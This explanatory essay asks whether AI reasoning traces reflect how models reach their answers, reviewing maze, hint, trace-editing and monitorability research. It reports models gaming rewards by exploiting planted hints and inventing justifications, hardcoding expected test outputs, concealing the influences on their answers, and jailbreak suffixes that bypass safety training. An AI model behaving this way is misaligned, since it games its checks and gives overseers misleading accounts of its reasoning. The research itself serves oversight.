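Valmeekam and colleagues tried to address this with Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model already trained on general text. They trained it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the logs written out as English sentences. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models, but the scores don't seem to support that. On Wilson mazes the model scored 99.7% without any logs, so traces could barely improve its score. Only relevant traces helped on depth-first mazes, where it had more room to improve. It scored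 78.2% without logs, 76.6% with swapped logs and 99.3% with correct ones, and all of its correct paths in that last condition followed a valid log.

The drunkard's-walk mazes complicate this, because the model did best on them with no logs (61.5%, against 53.4% with correct logs and 38.1% with swapped ones). Valmeekam and colleagues also point out that Qwen3-8B may have seen mazes before. Still, their larger model gives reason to doubt that the small models' most striking result applies generally.

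Other evidence from pretrained models is more favourable to Kambhampati and colleagues. They describe experiments in which their group trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions by first solving smaller sub-problems. Models trained on wrong intermediate steps and correct final answers did better than models trained on correct steps. So the effect isn't limited to mazes or tiny models, although these models also learned to imitate traces that somebody else had prepared. A model like R1 also goes through reinforcement learning on its own traces, and may come to rely on them either more or less.

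Even if we accept all these results, some traces could still be meaningful. Kambhampati and colleagues agree that traces can have meaning that people can interpret, but say they needn't, and that any such meaning may be a coincidence inherited from human text in the training data. That is a reasonable warning against trusting an answer because its trace looks sensible. It is weaker support for a rule about what to call every trace, because some traces may deserve to be called thoughts and others not.

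They also say that no theory links the meaning of the tokens to the answer, beyond the fact that earlier tokens change the probabilities of later ones. For some problems, there is a simple theory. Euclid's method on a pair of 100-digit numbers, for instance, needs more successive divisions than a network can do in one pass. If a model solves such a problem by that method and without a tool, its text must have carried the intermediate results forward. The text might do so in a code that no reader could follow, but it would still be carrying information about the problem, which the swapped logs could not do.

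### Traces as an addition to the prompt

If the content of a trace can be irrelevant, something else has to explain why writing it helps. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, as a speculation, that a trace is an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. They put the idea as an inequality:

```
P( Sol( LLM(T + PA), T ) )  >  P( Sol( LLM(T), T ) )
```

T is the task and PA is the added text (the "prompt augmentation"). LLM(x) is what the model writes after x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. The inequality means that the model is more likely to solve the task with the added text than without it. Training then amounts to learning a function that produces a helpful PA for each task. PA need not make sense to a person. Kambhampati and colleagues point to attacks on chatbots in which adding apparent gibberish to a prompt gets the model to ignore its safety training.

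Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that he thinks a reasoning model mostly does "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to the former. In his view, the trace changes the context so that the model is more likely to produce something close to what it learned in training. He compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where related words may help but it barely matters what they are. He also doubts that models describe each step before giving a solution, because he thinks this is much harder for a language model than guessing the solution.

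As it stands, the inequality is too general to count against the opposing view. A correct written remainder also makes a right answer more likely, so it too is a prompt augmentation. Kambhampati's account is a real alternative because it also claims that the added text works by prompting recall, not by recording results. Editing a written remainder, as in the test that changes 147 to 141, could help distinguish the two accounts, because the answer should reliably follow the new number only if the trace records results.

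The blogger chrhenning finds a simpler explanation in the same paper, which is that a longer text gives the model more computation, whatever its content. If so, even a row of dots might help, and researchers have tried this. But extra computation alone doesn't easily explain why accuracy fell when Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and swapped logs, since the models in the mixed condition had just as much opportunity to write. The form of the text seems to have affected accuracy even where its relevance to the maze did not.

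### Whether users are misled

The group's evidence about users comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The researchers recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each of them eight problems in maths, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Most of the problems were too hard for participants to solve unaided. For each problem, they judged whether an answer from DeepSeek-R1 was right, and earned a 25-cent bonus if they judged correctly. Half the answers were wrong.

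One group of 25 saw only the answers. The others saw each answer with R1's raw trace, a summary of the trace, another model's argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
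| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. *Position* cites the study as showing that people who see a trace or a summary are more likely to accept wrong answers. The figures don't support this. People accepted wrong answers about equally often with the raw trace and with neither a trace nor a summary, and slightly less often with the summary. The trace made them accept more of the right answers. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and by that measure too, the group that saw neither did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the group that saw traces. Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 58.9% of answers correctly with a trace and 46.7% without one.

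Each percentage in the table is based on about a hundred judgements, so differences of five or seven points could easily be due to chance. So could the apparent advantage of seeing both sides.

The study's other results also indicate that people's sense of understanding how a model reached its answer is a poor guide to whether they do. When participants said a trace had helped them understand this, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, though only half of all the answers were right. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers and judged more accurately. Of the four kinds of text, they rated raw traces the least helpful for understanding how the AI got its answer. They rated the one-sided argument the most helpful, though another model had written it after the answer was produced.

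But the study compared different texts, so it didn't test whether the label itself misleads readers. Testing that would require showing everyone the same trace, headed "Thinking" for some and "Intermediate tokens" for others. Without such an experiment, the claim that the word itself causes misplaced trust is a plausible guess.

### Whether researchers are misled

Kambhampati and colleagues give several examples of how they think calling traces thoughts has misled researchers. One is the assumption that a longer trace means more effort. Developers celebrated when training made traces longer, as a sign that models were learning to think, and later when other methods made them shorter, as a sign of efficient thinking.

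In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used the Wilson maze model to test the assumption that longer traces mean harder problems. They measured a maze's difficulty by the length of A*'s log. On new Wilson mazes, trace length followed difficulty closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in the later analysis in *Beyond Semantics* (1 would mean that ranking the mazes by trace length and by difficulty gave the same order). On Searchformer mazes the correlation was 0.02. The researchers then gave the model 100 grids with no walls, which A* solves with very little searching. The model solved five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. The researchers concluded that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, not how hard it is.

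This is a good reason not to infer effort from the length of a trace when the kind of problem is unfamiliar to the model, but a weaker one when the model can solve the problem. The Wilson model solved none of the Searchformer mazes, so its traces there record a breakdown, and a confused person may also go on for far too long. The evidence from R1 is mixed. Marjanović and colleagues found that it wrote longer traces for sentences that people find hard to process, but it also reasoned in circles about simple sentences included for comparison.

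*Position* also disputes DeepSeek's claim that R1-Zero's increasingly long responses showed it was learning to reason. It argues that training divides the final reward equally among the tokens of a response, and that this favours longer text even when the extra text does nothing useful.

Kambhampati and colleagues also object to efforts to make traces readable. DeepSeek retrained its model partly to stop it mixing English and Chinese, and they say this made its answers less accurate without any measured gain in the validity of the traces. They recommend training models to write whatever text produces the best answers, even if nobody can read it, and relying on outside checks of the answers for assurance. This goes well beyond a change of vocabulary, and someone could accept their view of the word "thought" and still want readable traces. If traces often carry information about how a model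 reached its answer, making them unreadable would lose that information, and answers to many questions can't be reliably checked from outside.

### Does it matter if the models work?

When Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI about research of this kind, he dismissed what he called "scientific" papers from the previous summer. He singled out a study by Apple researchers, who had reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles. Bubeck attributed that result to a quirk of training in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He said the model that solved the geometry problem in May 2026 reasons "like a human would". He thinks it's more productive to discuss what models can do than to qualify it by how they do it.

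Bubeck may well be right about the Apple study, but that doesn't answer Kambhampati, who accepts that the models get remarkable results and called these "wondrous times". They disagree about what the text shows. A correct proof is excellent evidence that a model can produce correct proofs, but not that its trace explains how, since the small maze models also found correct paths after writing logs of the wrong maze. And the text Bubeck pointed to as the model's chain of thought was a rewritten summary, which is worse evidence of the process than a raw trace.

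Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a position between the two. She told the magazine that reasoning traces improve performance, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of it isn't useful and can be removed. She thinks whether this matters depends on what people want from the system. Biologists use AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes, without knowing what statistical associations it relies on, because its predictions seem to work. But she also thinks people need a system to give right answers for the right reasons before they can trust it, including on questions where the result is hard to check.

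Mitchell's position fits the evidence better than either alternative because it allows that a model can succeed even when its trace doesn't explain its answer, and that traces may matter in some models even if they are irrelevant in another.

### Other names

Kambhampati and colleagues list terms to avoid and terms to use instead on the web page for their paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026). They recommend saying that a model is "generating intermediate tokens", not that it is "thinking". They reject "reasoning trace" as well as "thought", and offer "derivational trace" as a neutral replacement, though each of the names in use still assumes something.

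| Name | What it assumes about the text |
|---|---|
| Thought, thinking | That it is a mental episode or state, or does the work of one |
| Chain of thought | That its steps follow from one another |
| Reasoning trace | That it records, or at least accompanies, reasoning |
| Derivational trace | That it sets out a derivation |
| Scratchpad | That the model uses it as working |
| Prompt augmentation | That it helps by changing the context for the answer |
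| Mumblings | That what it says hardly matters |
| Intermediate tokens | That it comes between the prompt and the answer |

"Derivational trace" is an odd choice for this group. A derivation is a series of steps from which a result follows, and the group's main finding is that the result need not follow from the steps. The name fits a log produced by A* better than one from a model trained on swapped logs. Kambhampati's informal word, "mumblings", has the opposite problem, because it implies that a trace's content is incidental before anyone has tested that trace.

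"Intermediate tokens" makes the fewest assumptions, and it passes McDermott's test almost as well as G0034 does. But it also covers tool calls, which come between the prompt and the answer too, and which the group itself wants to keep separate. "Reasoning trace" picks out the right text, and most readers will understand it even if they doubt that any reasoning took place. Quanta Magazine's essay compares such terms to "horsepower", which nobody takes to mean that an engine contains horses. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because engineers agree on exactly what horsepower is and how to measure it, while people who use "thought" of a model may mean any of several things.

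Renaming traces would also leave their wording unchanged. Mitchell told the magazine that people react to language by treating whatever produced it as human. Wording such as "hmm, wait, let me check that" invites this reaction whatever heading appears above it.

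## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

The maze experiments did not settle whether a model that writes a relevant trace uses it. To find out, researchers have to change the trace or the prompt and see what happens to the answer.

Researchers usually call this property faithfulness. A trace is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A faithful trace can still be incorrect, as when a model makes an arithmetic error, writes it down and gets the wrong answer because of it. And a flawless proof is unfaithful if the model took the answer from a hint and then wrote the proof to fit. The distinction matters because many researchers treat traces as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of the papers that used chains of thought in one year (244 of 1,000) also presented them as a way to interpret the model.

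### From prompt to trace to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, make the definition more exact. They call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. In a faithful case, whatever determines the answer travels from P through C to A. In an unfaithful one, some of it goes straight from P to A. They set three conditions:

```
Sufficiency:    H(A | C) is low
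Completeness:   I(P; A | C) ≈ 0
Necessity:      changing C changes A
```

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Someone who thinks a model is equally likely to choose any of four options has 2 bits of uncertainty about its choice. If they can tell from the trace which option it will choose, H(A | C) is 0. I(P; A | C) is how much reading the prompt as well would reduce any remaining uncertainty. Nobody can check the third condition by reading, because it concerns what would happen if the trace were different.

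Jia and colleagues describe the conditions as logically independent, but the first implies the second. If the trace leaves a reader with almost no uncertainty about the answer, the prompt can't remove much more. So a trace that ends "the answer is B" is both sufficient and complete, even if the model took B from a hint that doesn't appear in the trace. The trace may also be necessary. The model could settle on B because of the hint, generate an argument for B, and then copy B from its own text. The answer would then depend on the trace, even though the trace gives the wrong reasons for it. The three conditions therefore test whether the answer depends on the trace, but not whether the trace explains the answer.

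*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) builds on work by Emmons and colleagues (2025) to distinguish two roles a trace can play. In "CoT-as-computation", the model uses the text to reach its answer. In "CoT-as-rationalisation", the model reaches its answer first and then writes plausible reasoning for it.

A trace can be correct in every line and still be a rationalisation of an answer the model had already reached. For example, a model might find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 in one pass, before it writes anything, and then write out the three divisions correctly. Even when the model does use the trace to compute its answer, the trace can be incomplete, since the model may also use information it never writes down.

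### When the working has to be in the text

For hard enough problems, there is an argument that the trace can't be mere rationalisation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about 40 researchers including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, put it roughly like this:

1. Some tasks take a long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before.
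2. A model can perform only a limited number of such steps in one forward pass.
3. Results from the top layers can get back to the bottom ones only through tokens that the model writes.
4. So if a model completes such a task, some of its intermediate results must have passed through the text.

The conclusion is about what the task requires, which can be hard to know. A model asked for the greatest common divisor of two hundred-digit numbers might have memorised the answer or might find a shorter method than Euclid's. If the question is multiple choice, it might guess.

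The argument also doesn't require the text to be readable. A hundred-digit remainder contains about 332 bits of information, and one token carries less than 18, so a model needs at least 19 tokens to pass the whole remainder on. Those tokens could be digits, or any other words if the model had learned a code in which they stood for digits. Korbak and colleagues accept this, but they expect models to write readably because models first learn from human text. They combine the two claims in the externalised reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks the model must use its text as working memory, and by default people can understand that text. The need for working memory follows from how the network is built, whereas readability is a feature of current models that could stop being true.

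The argument also doesn't show that all of a model's reasoning is in the text. A model could write out the laborious part of a plan, such as the order in which to edit a set of files, without giving the reason for the edits. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a trace might contain only benign-looking reasoning even on a hard task.

On easier tasks, a model may still write down its reasoning, but only because training has given it the habit. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity rather than a necessity, and think further training could remove it. Most faithfulness experiments used questions that models could answer without writing much, so they tested the propensity.

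### Cutting and editing the trace

The most direct experiment is to interfere with the trace. Lanham and colleagues introduced the main versions in 2023. In one, the experimenter cuts the trace short and asks for the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the rest of the text to reach it. The experimenter can also insert a mistake or reword the trace, as with the line about the remainder 147.

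Li, Damianou and colleagues inserted flawed reasoning halfway through the traces of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it judged whether requests for music playlists were harmful. They called a case hard if the flawed step changed the model's verdict and easy if it didn't. The step disturbed the model's activations lastingly in hard cases but only briefly in easy ones, so the model seems to have kept using the step in the hard cases and dropped it in the easy ones. But some difference inside the network was to be expected, because they had sorted the cases by whether the verdict changed.

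Editing a trace shows how the model responds to text it didn't write, which it might treat differently from its own. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments that insert into the model's trace an invented reason for leaving an obvious item out of the answer. One inserted reason is that the model should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. In another, the model declares that it hates humans and that Einstein was one. If Einstein then disappears from the answer, the trace has influenced it, and the experimenters can check whether the model discloses the reason. The paper concludes that the inserted text changes the answer and that the model won't say so. Such a model meets the necessity condition but gives its user a misleading account, so dependence on the trace doesn't guarantee that the model will be candid about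 it.

### A multiple-choice question with a planted hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the other common test in 2023. Researchers ask a question with and without a feature that pushes the model towards a particular option, and check whether the trace mentions that feature. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the feature changes the answer but no trace mentions it, the question must affect the answer in some way other than through what the trace says.

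Suppose an experimenter asks a model for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, with the options (A) 3, (B) 7, (C) 21 and (D) 63. The model picks C, the correct answer, in all 20 runs. The experimenter then adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the model picks B in 18 of 20 runs. The hint has clearly changed the model's behaviour, but what a reader may conclude about any one run depends on its trace.

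| What the trace contains | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| "The professor thinks it's 7, and he's probably right." | B | The model disclosed the hint, and the comparison between runs supports what it wrote. |
| Three correct divisions, ending in 21 | B | The written working didn't determine the answer. Something that the trace leaves out did. |
| Divisions with a false remainder, ending in 7 | B | Undecided. The answer may have followed from the false remainder, or the model may have settled on B and made the working fit. |
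| "I'm ignoring the professor. 7 divides both numbers, so it's 7." | B | The arithmetic is true, but the statement about the professor is almost certainly false. |
| "The professor thinks it's 7, but the divisions give 21." | C | The hint failed, so researchers leave this run out of the count. |

The third trace needs more experiments. The experimenter could correct the false remainder and see whether the answer changes to C. She could also paste the whole trace after the original question, without the hint. If the model still answers B, the trace carries the hint's effect. Neither experiment would show why the model wrote the false remainder.

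The usual scoring rule is much cruder than the table. It counts the first trace as faithful and the next three as unfaithful.

### Anthropic's hint study and METR's reply

In 2025 Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using questions from two standard exams, MMLU and the harder GPQA. It used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, invented metadata containing the answer, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and giving the correct answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it in 25% of traces on average, and R1 in 39%. For the class of hints that included the unauthorised-access message, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

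The traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer than the ones that included it, so the models weren't leaving it out for brevity. Anthropic also trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its trace and so mention more of what influenced it. The rate at which Claude mentioned the hint rose at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20%.

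The most worrying result came from an experiment on reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Anthropic planted hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded the model for choosing those answers. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often made up a justification for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, the model has to pick which of four things raises the risk of cancer, a hint points to fish, and the model argues at length for fish.

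Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were not hard enough to make the models use their traces. METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, addressed this weakness in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It replaced the exam questions with maths problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that the model got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model then got one right when given a clue, it must have used the clue.

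METR wrote 131 clues, many of which required some reasoning to work out. One clue, a record of a change to a computer program, gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the clue points to 4,056. For each clue, METR measured the probability that a model gave to the right reading without writing any reasoning. METR called the clue trivial if this probability was 99% or more, and classed it as requiring a trace if it was 1% or less. METR reproduced three of Anthropic's clues, and all three were trivial for every model it tested.

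The result was the opposite for clues that required a trace. In 21,272 runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working on the clue nor mentioned having it.

This result depends heavily on the standard of faithfulness. By a strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR's relaxed standard also accepts a trace that contains every major step from the clue to the answer. In METR's invented example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The trace claims that the model dreamed about multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 16 + 7 = 23 and gives 23 as the answer. The relaxed standard accepts this trace because it includes all the arithmetic, even though the story about the dream is false.

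As the necessity argument predicts, the text includes working that the model can't do without writing it down, but it need not include the source of that working. The result is less reassuring about behaviour that takes little working. Deciding to flatter the user or copy an answer key is more like using Anthropic's trivial clues than METR's hard ones.

METR's prompt may also have made the models more likely to mention the clues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored the clues, so METR wrote an unnatural prompt that made the models use them, and this may have drawn their attention to the clues. METR shared this concern, and had people spend 119 hours trying to write prompts that would make the models hide their use of the clues. It reports that its findings held up under modest pressure of this kind.

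### Leaving out a cause and stating a false one

The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment didn't mention that the stockings' position had affected their choice, and nearly all of them denied that it had. The denial is more misleading than the omission. A reader who knows that every explanation leaves something out won't take silence about position as proof that it had no effect, but a denial gives her a false belief.

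Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incomplete traces with unfaithful ones. A network's computation spreads over many layers and positions, and a trace has to compress it into a sequence of sentences, so a missing hint may mean only that the trace is incomplete. They gave small Llama and Gemma models three kinds of hint, and by the usual rule at least 80% of the traces were unfaithful. In another test of the same traces, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one, so those traces had affected the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

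Their most informative experiment swaps traces between prompts. For each question the model writes an old trace without the hint and a new trace with it. The new trace doesn't mention the hint. They then compare the probability of the hinted answer, B:

```
Direct effect    =  P(B | question + hint, old trace)  −  P(B | question, old trace)
Indirect effect  =  P(B | question, new trace)         −  P(B | question, old trace)
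```

The direct effect is how much the hint changes the answer while the trace stays the same. The indirect effect is how much the trace written with the hint changes the answer once the hint is removed. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was mostly larger when the hint was metadata that gave the answer, and the indirect effect was mostly larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the right options. So a hint the model doesn't mention can still affect the answer by changing what the model writes.

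This shows that a trace that omits the hint can still affect the answer. It is weaker evidence that the trace's argument causes the effect, because some of the traces state an answer before the model gives its final one, and pasting in a text that says "the answer is B" would make B more likely.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. This share rose steadily with more samples, and for Gemma with the professor's hint it was close to 90% at 16 samples. They take the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning involved the hint even when a trace didn't mention it, and that the model just lacked room to mention it in a single trace. But the same rise would occur if the model mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its traces, since the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 89%. In that case, someone reading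 a single trace would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

The distinction between an incomplete account of the reasoning and a deceitful one is fair, but relying on it too heavily is a problem. An omission can do as much damage as a lie when someone is reading the trace to find out whether a model cheated. Anthropic's reward-hacking traces are worse than incomplete, since they present a bad argument as if it were the reason for the answer. A reader will come away with a false belief about the model even if no sentence in the trace makes a false claim about it.

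### The hint test on newer models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models, the newest from early 2026, on 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a model changed its answer to the one a hint pointed to. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters active for each token explained almost none of the difference between models. Models from the same company also differed, with QwQ-32B at 56.3% and the newer Qwen3.5-27B at 68.3%.

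R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study but only 39% in Anthropic's, so the results don't establish that newer models are more candid. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the version of R1 may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The choice of judge greatly affects the results. Young's main figures come from asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether each trace depended on the hint rather than just mentioning it. His second method accepted any trace containing a telltale phrase and passed the rest to a panel of three other models.

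| | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Hint: a professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hint: "you gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Hint: answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion suggests that models nearly always mention the professor but often don't give his opinion as the reason for their answer. Many of those traces may resemble the fourth row of the worked example. The panel also read only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, roughly a thousand tokens, but half of one model's traces were longer than 3,800 tokens. And because Young took only one unhinted answer per question, some of the answers counted as influenced may have changed for other reasons, leaving no influence to acknowledge.

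Models were more likely to acknowledge hints that involved breaking a rule than hints that put social pressure on them. Young cites a similar contrast in a study of R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A person might also mention a stolen answer key but see no need to mention a useful suggestion.

Users who see only the final answer miss most of the evidence about hints. A simple keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 influenced cases by where the model acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement was only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in both in about 32%, and in neither in 11.8%. Answers normally leave out most of the working, so Young goes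 too far in reading this gap as models suppressing what they recognise internally.

### Scoring one step at a time

A test of the whole trace can't identify which parts mattered. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues at Northeastern University and Berkeley score each step separately. They stop the model just after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability it gives to the answer it reached after its full trace. They then make small random changes to the numbers in the step and record the probability again.

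They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. The first comparison shows whether the model needs the step when it has everything before it. The second shows whether the step can steer the model to the answer when the rest is unreliable. The step's score is the average of the two differences, ignoring their signs:

```
TTS(s)  =  ½ · ( |change with intact context|  +  |change with altered context| )
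```

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the final answer from 0.90 to 0.88 in the intact context, and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the altered one. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.02 and 0.20, which is 0.11. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability by half a percentage point or less on average.

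The revised version of the paper includes models from 2026. By this measure, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on MATH, a standard set of maths problems, were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. High- and low-scoring steps alternated within the same trace. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks of earlier work. In one example, the model writes a correct check, but when the experimenters alter the numbers before it, the model gives the wrong answer despite the check.

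Those percentages probably overstate how much of a trace has no effect on the answer. The score measures a step's effect on an answer given immediately, but many steps have their effect later. In a problem with two hundred divisions, the first remainder is essential. But a model interrupted just after writing it can predict almost nothing about the final answer, whether the remainder is right or wrong, so the step would score close to zero. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, as they would if the score missed delayed effects. A low score can also mean that the model corrected the altered number.

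They report two further results that partly answer the objection. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished traces and asked for the answer again, the models' accuracy stayed about the same. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps. So the models could do without the low-scoring steps once they had the high-scoring ones, though they may have needed the low-scoring steps to write the high-scoring ones.

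Zhao and colleagues also trained a model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 of its own shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488. They describe this as a 66% reduction, but the traces shrank by a third, *to* 66% of their original length. This result suggests that the model didn't need about a third of the text it had been writing, but it doesn't support a figure of 60%.

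### Training the answer to go through the trace

Outcome-based training rewards a right answer equally whether or not the trace shows how the model reached it. Pavel Izmailov of New York University, who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, told Quanta Magazine that the chances that current methods encourage faithful traces are "not very high".

Jia and colleagues watched the problem develop in small models. They trained Gemma3-1B on arithmetic questions that came with a professor's guess, which was right three times in four. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed the guess even when it was wrong, and seldom mentioned it. They also trained Gemma3-4B to repair faulty programs, rewarding it for passing tests it could see. It learned to write programs that just listed the expected outputs. These passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the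 hidden ones, and the traces almost never revealed what the model was doing.

They then changed the training. The reward stayed the same, but in their most consistent method only the trace's tokens contributed directly to the weight updates. In another method, the answer's tokens could not attend to the prompt while the program calculated the update. Both methods are meant to make the model learn through the trace rather than through a shortcut from the prompt.

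To check the result on arithmetic, Jia and colleagues changed the professor's number in either the prompt or the trace. After ordinary training, changing it in the prompt affected the answer more. After training with either of these two methods, changing it in the trace had at least about as much effect as changing it in the prompt. On the faulty programs, the models still cheated, but far more of their traces now contained the list of outputs.

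A third experiment tested whether the effect carried over to hints the model had not seen in training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. The model followed them about as often after ordinary training as after trace-only training. Its traces acknowledged the hints less and less as ordinary training went on, but explicit acknowledgement held steady with the trace-only method. A looser measure of acknowledgement reached about 90%. On the arithmetic task, at least, that kind of measure counted any trace containing the hinted number, including one that made up an argument for it.

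Jia and colleagues validated their general measures of faithfulness by comparing two models, one of which acknowledged hints in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%. The measures based on entropy and on the answer's sensitivity to each token ranked the models correctly, but one based on removing the trace ranked them in the wrong order. The measures need more testing, because a random ranking of two models would be correct half the time.

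The largest model trained with this method had 12 billion parameters. Only developers can try the method on the most capable closed models, because it changes how the model learns. Outsiders can't even run the editing tests on those models, since they never see the raw trace.

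## Traces made of dots, blank space or nothing

Experiments that edit a trace, or look for a hint in it, need a trace with words in it. A user who opens the "thinking" panel may instead find a row of dots, or nothing. This can happen in four ways:

- The model generated tokens with no content, such as dots, spaces or one phrase over and over.
- The model generated no trace.
- The model wrote an ordinary trace and the provider withheld it.
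- The model wrote an ordinary trace, but the program that should have extracted or summarised it returned nothing.

When a provider withholds a trace or a program loses it, the blank is evidence about the software around the model, not about the model's processing.

### How a trace goes missing

A trace is often empty because a developer has switched thinking off. Ronacher describes how DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek's models, puts the closing "think" tag at the start of the response, so the model goes straight to the answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) also used an empty trace to skip thinking. In Inspect, the testing software of UK AISI (Britain's AI Security Institute), setting a DeepSeek model's reasoning effort to "none" disables thinking. With gpt-oss, by contrast, the model itself may or may not open a trace.

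Further training can also stop a model from writing traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four small open reasoning models on chemistry questions, using sample responses that gave an explanation and an answer but no separate trace, as is common in ordinary training data. They then counted traces that were *empty* (tags with nothing between them), *missing* (no trace that a program could extract) or *truncated* (a trace that began but never properly ended). By the end of training, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B wrote no valid traces on chemistry questions, although their accuracy on them had risen to between 50% and 57%. These two models had learned to imitate examples without traces. Some of their working may have moved into the answer, since the examples put an explanation there.

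The loss seems to have mattered more for maths. After one version of this training, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace for 60% of a set of school maths problems and got 98% of those right. It got 80% right overall, so it must have solved only about half of the problems where it wrote no valid trace.

In a starker example, *The First Impression Problem* (2025) made DeepSeek-R1 skip its trace by starting its response with "The answer is:". The problem was to find the smallest number base in which more than ten two-digit numbers have digits that add up to the number's square root. (In base 13, for instance, 81 is written as 63, and 6 + 3 = 9.) The correct answer is 211, but R1 consistently gave numbers between 15 and 25. A missing trace doesn't always mean a bad answer, though, because newer models can solve more hard problems without detailed written steps, according to Inc. Russia's account of an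 OpenAI study.

Software can also lose a trace that the model did write. Arcee AI, which develops open models, warns in its documentation that if a certain setting is missing in vLLM, a program that serves models, the trace appears inside the answer with its tags. An app that looks for the trace in a separate field may well find nothing. For another fault, the documentation advises developers to replace a null value with an empty string. An app that does this to the trace field can't tell a trace that never arrived from an empty one.

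### Telling the causes apart

The best evidence is the raw output, followed by the number of reasoning tokens, which some providers report even when they hide the text.

| Cause of the blank | Reasoning tokens | Raw output |
|---|---|---|
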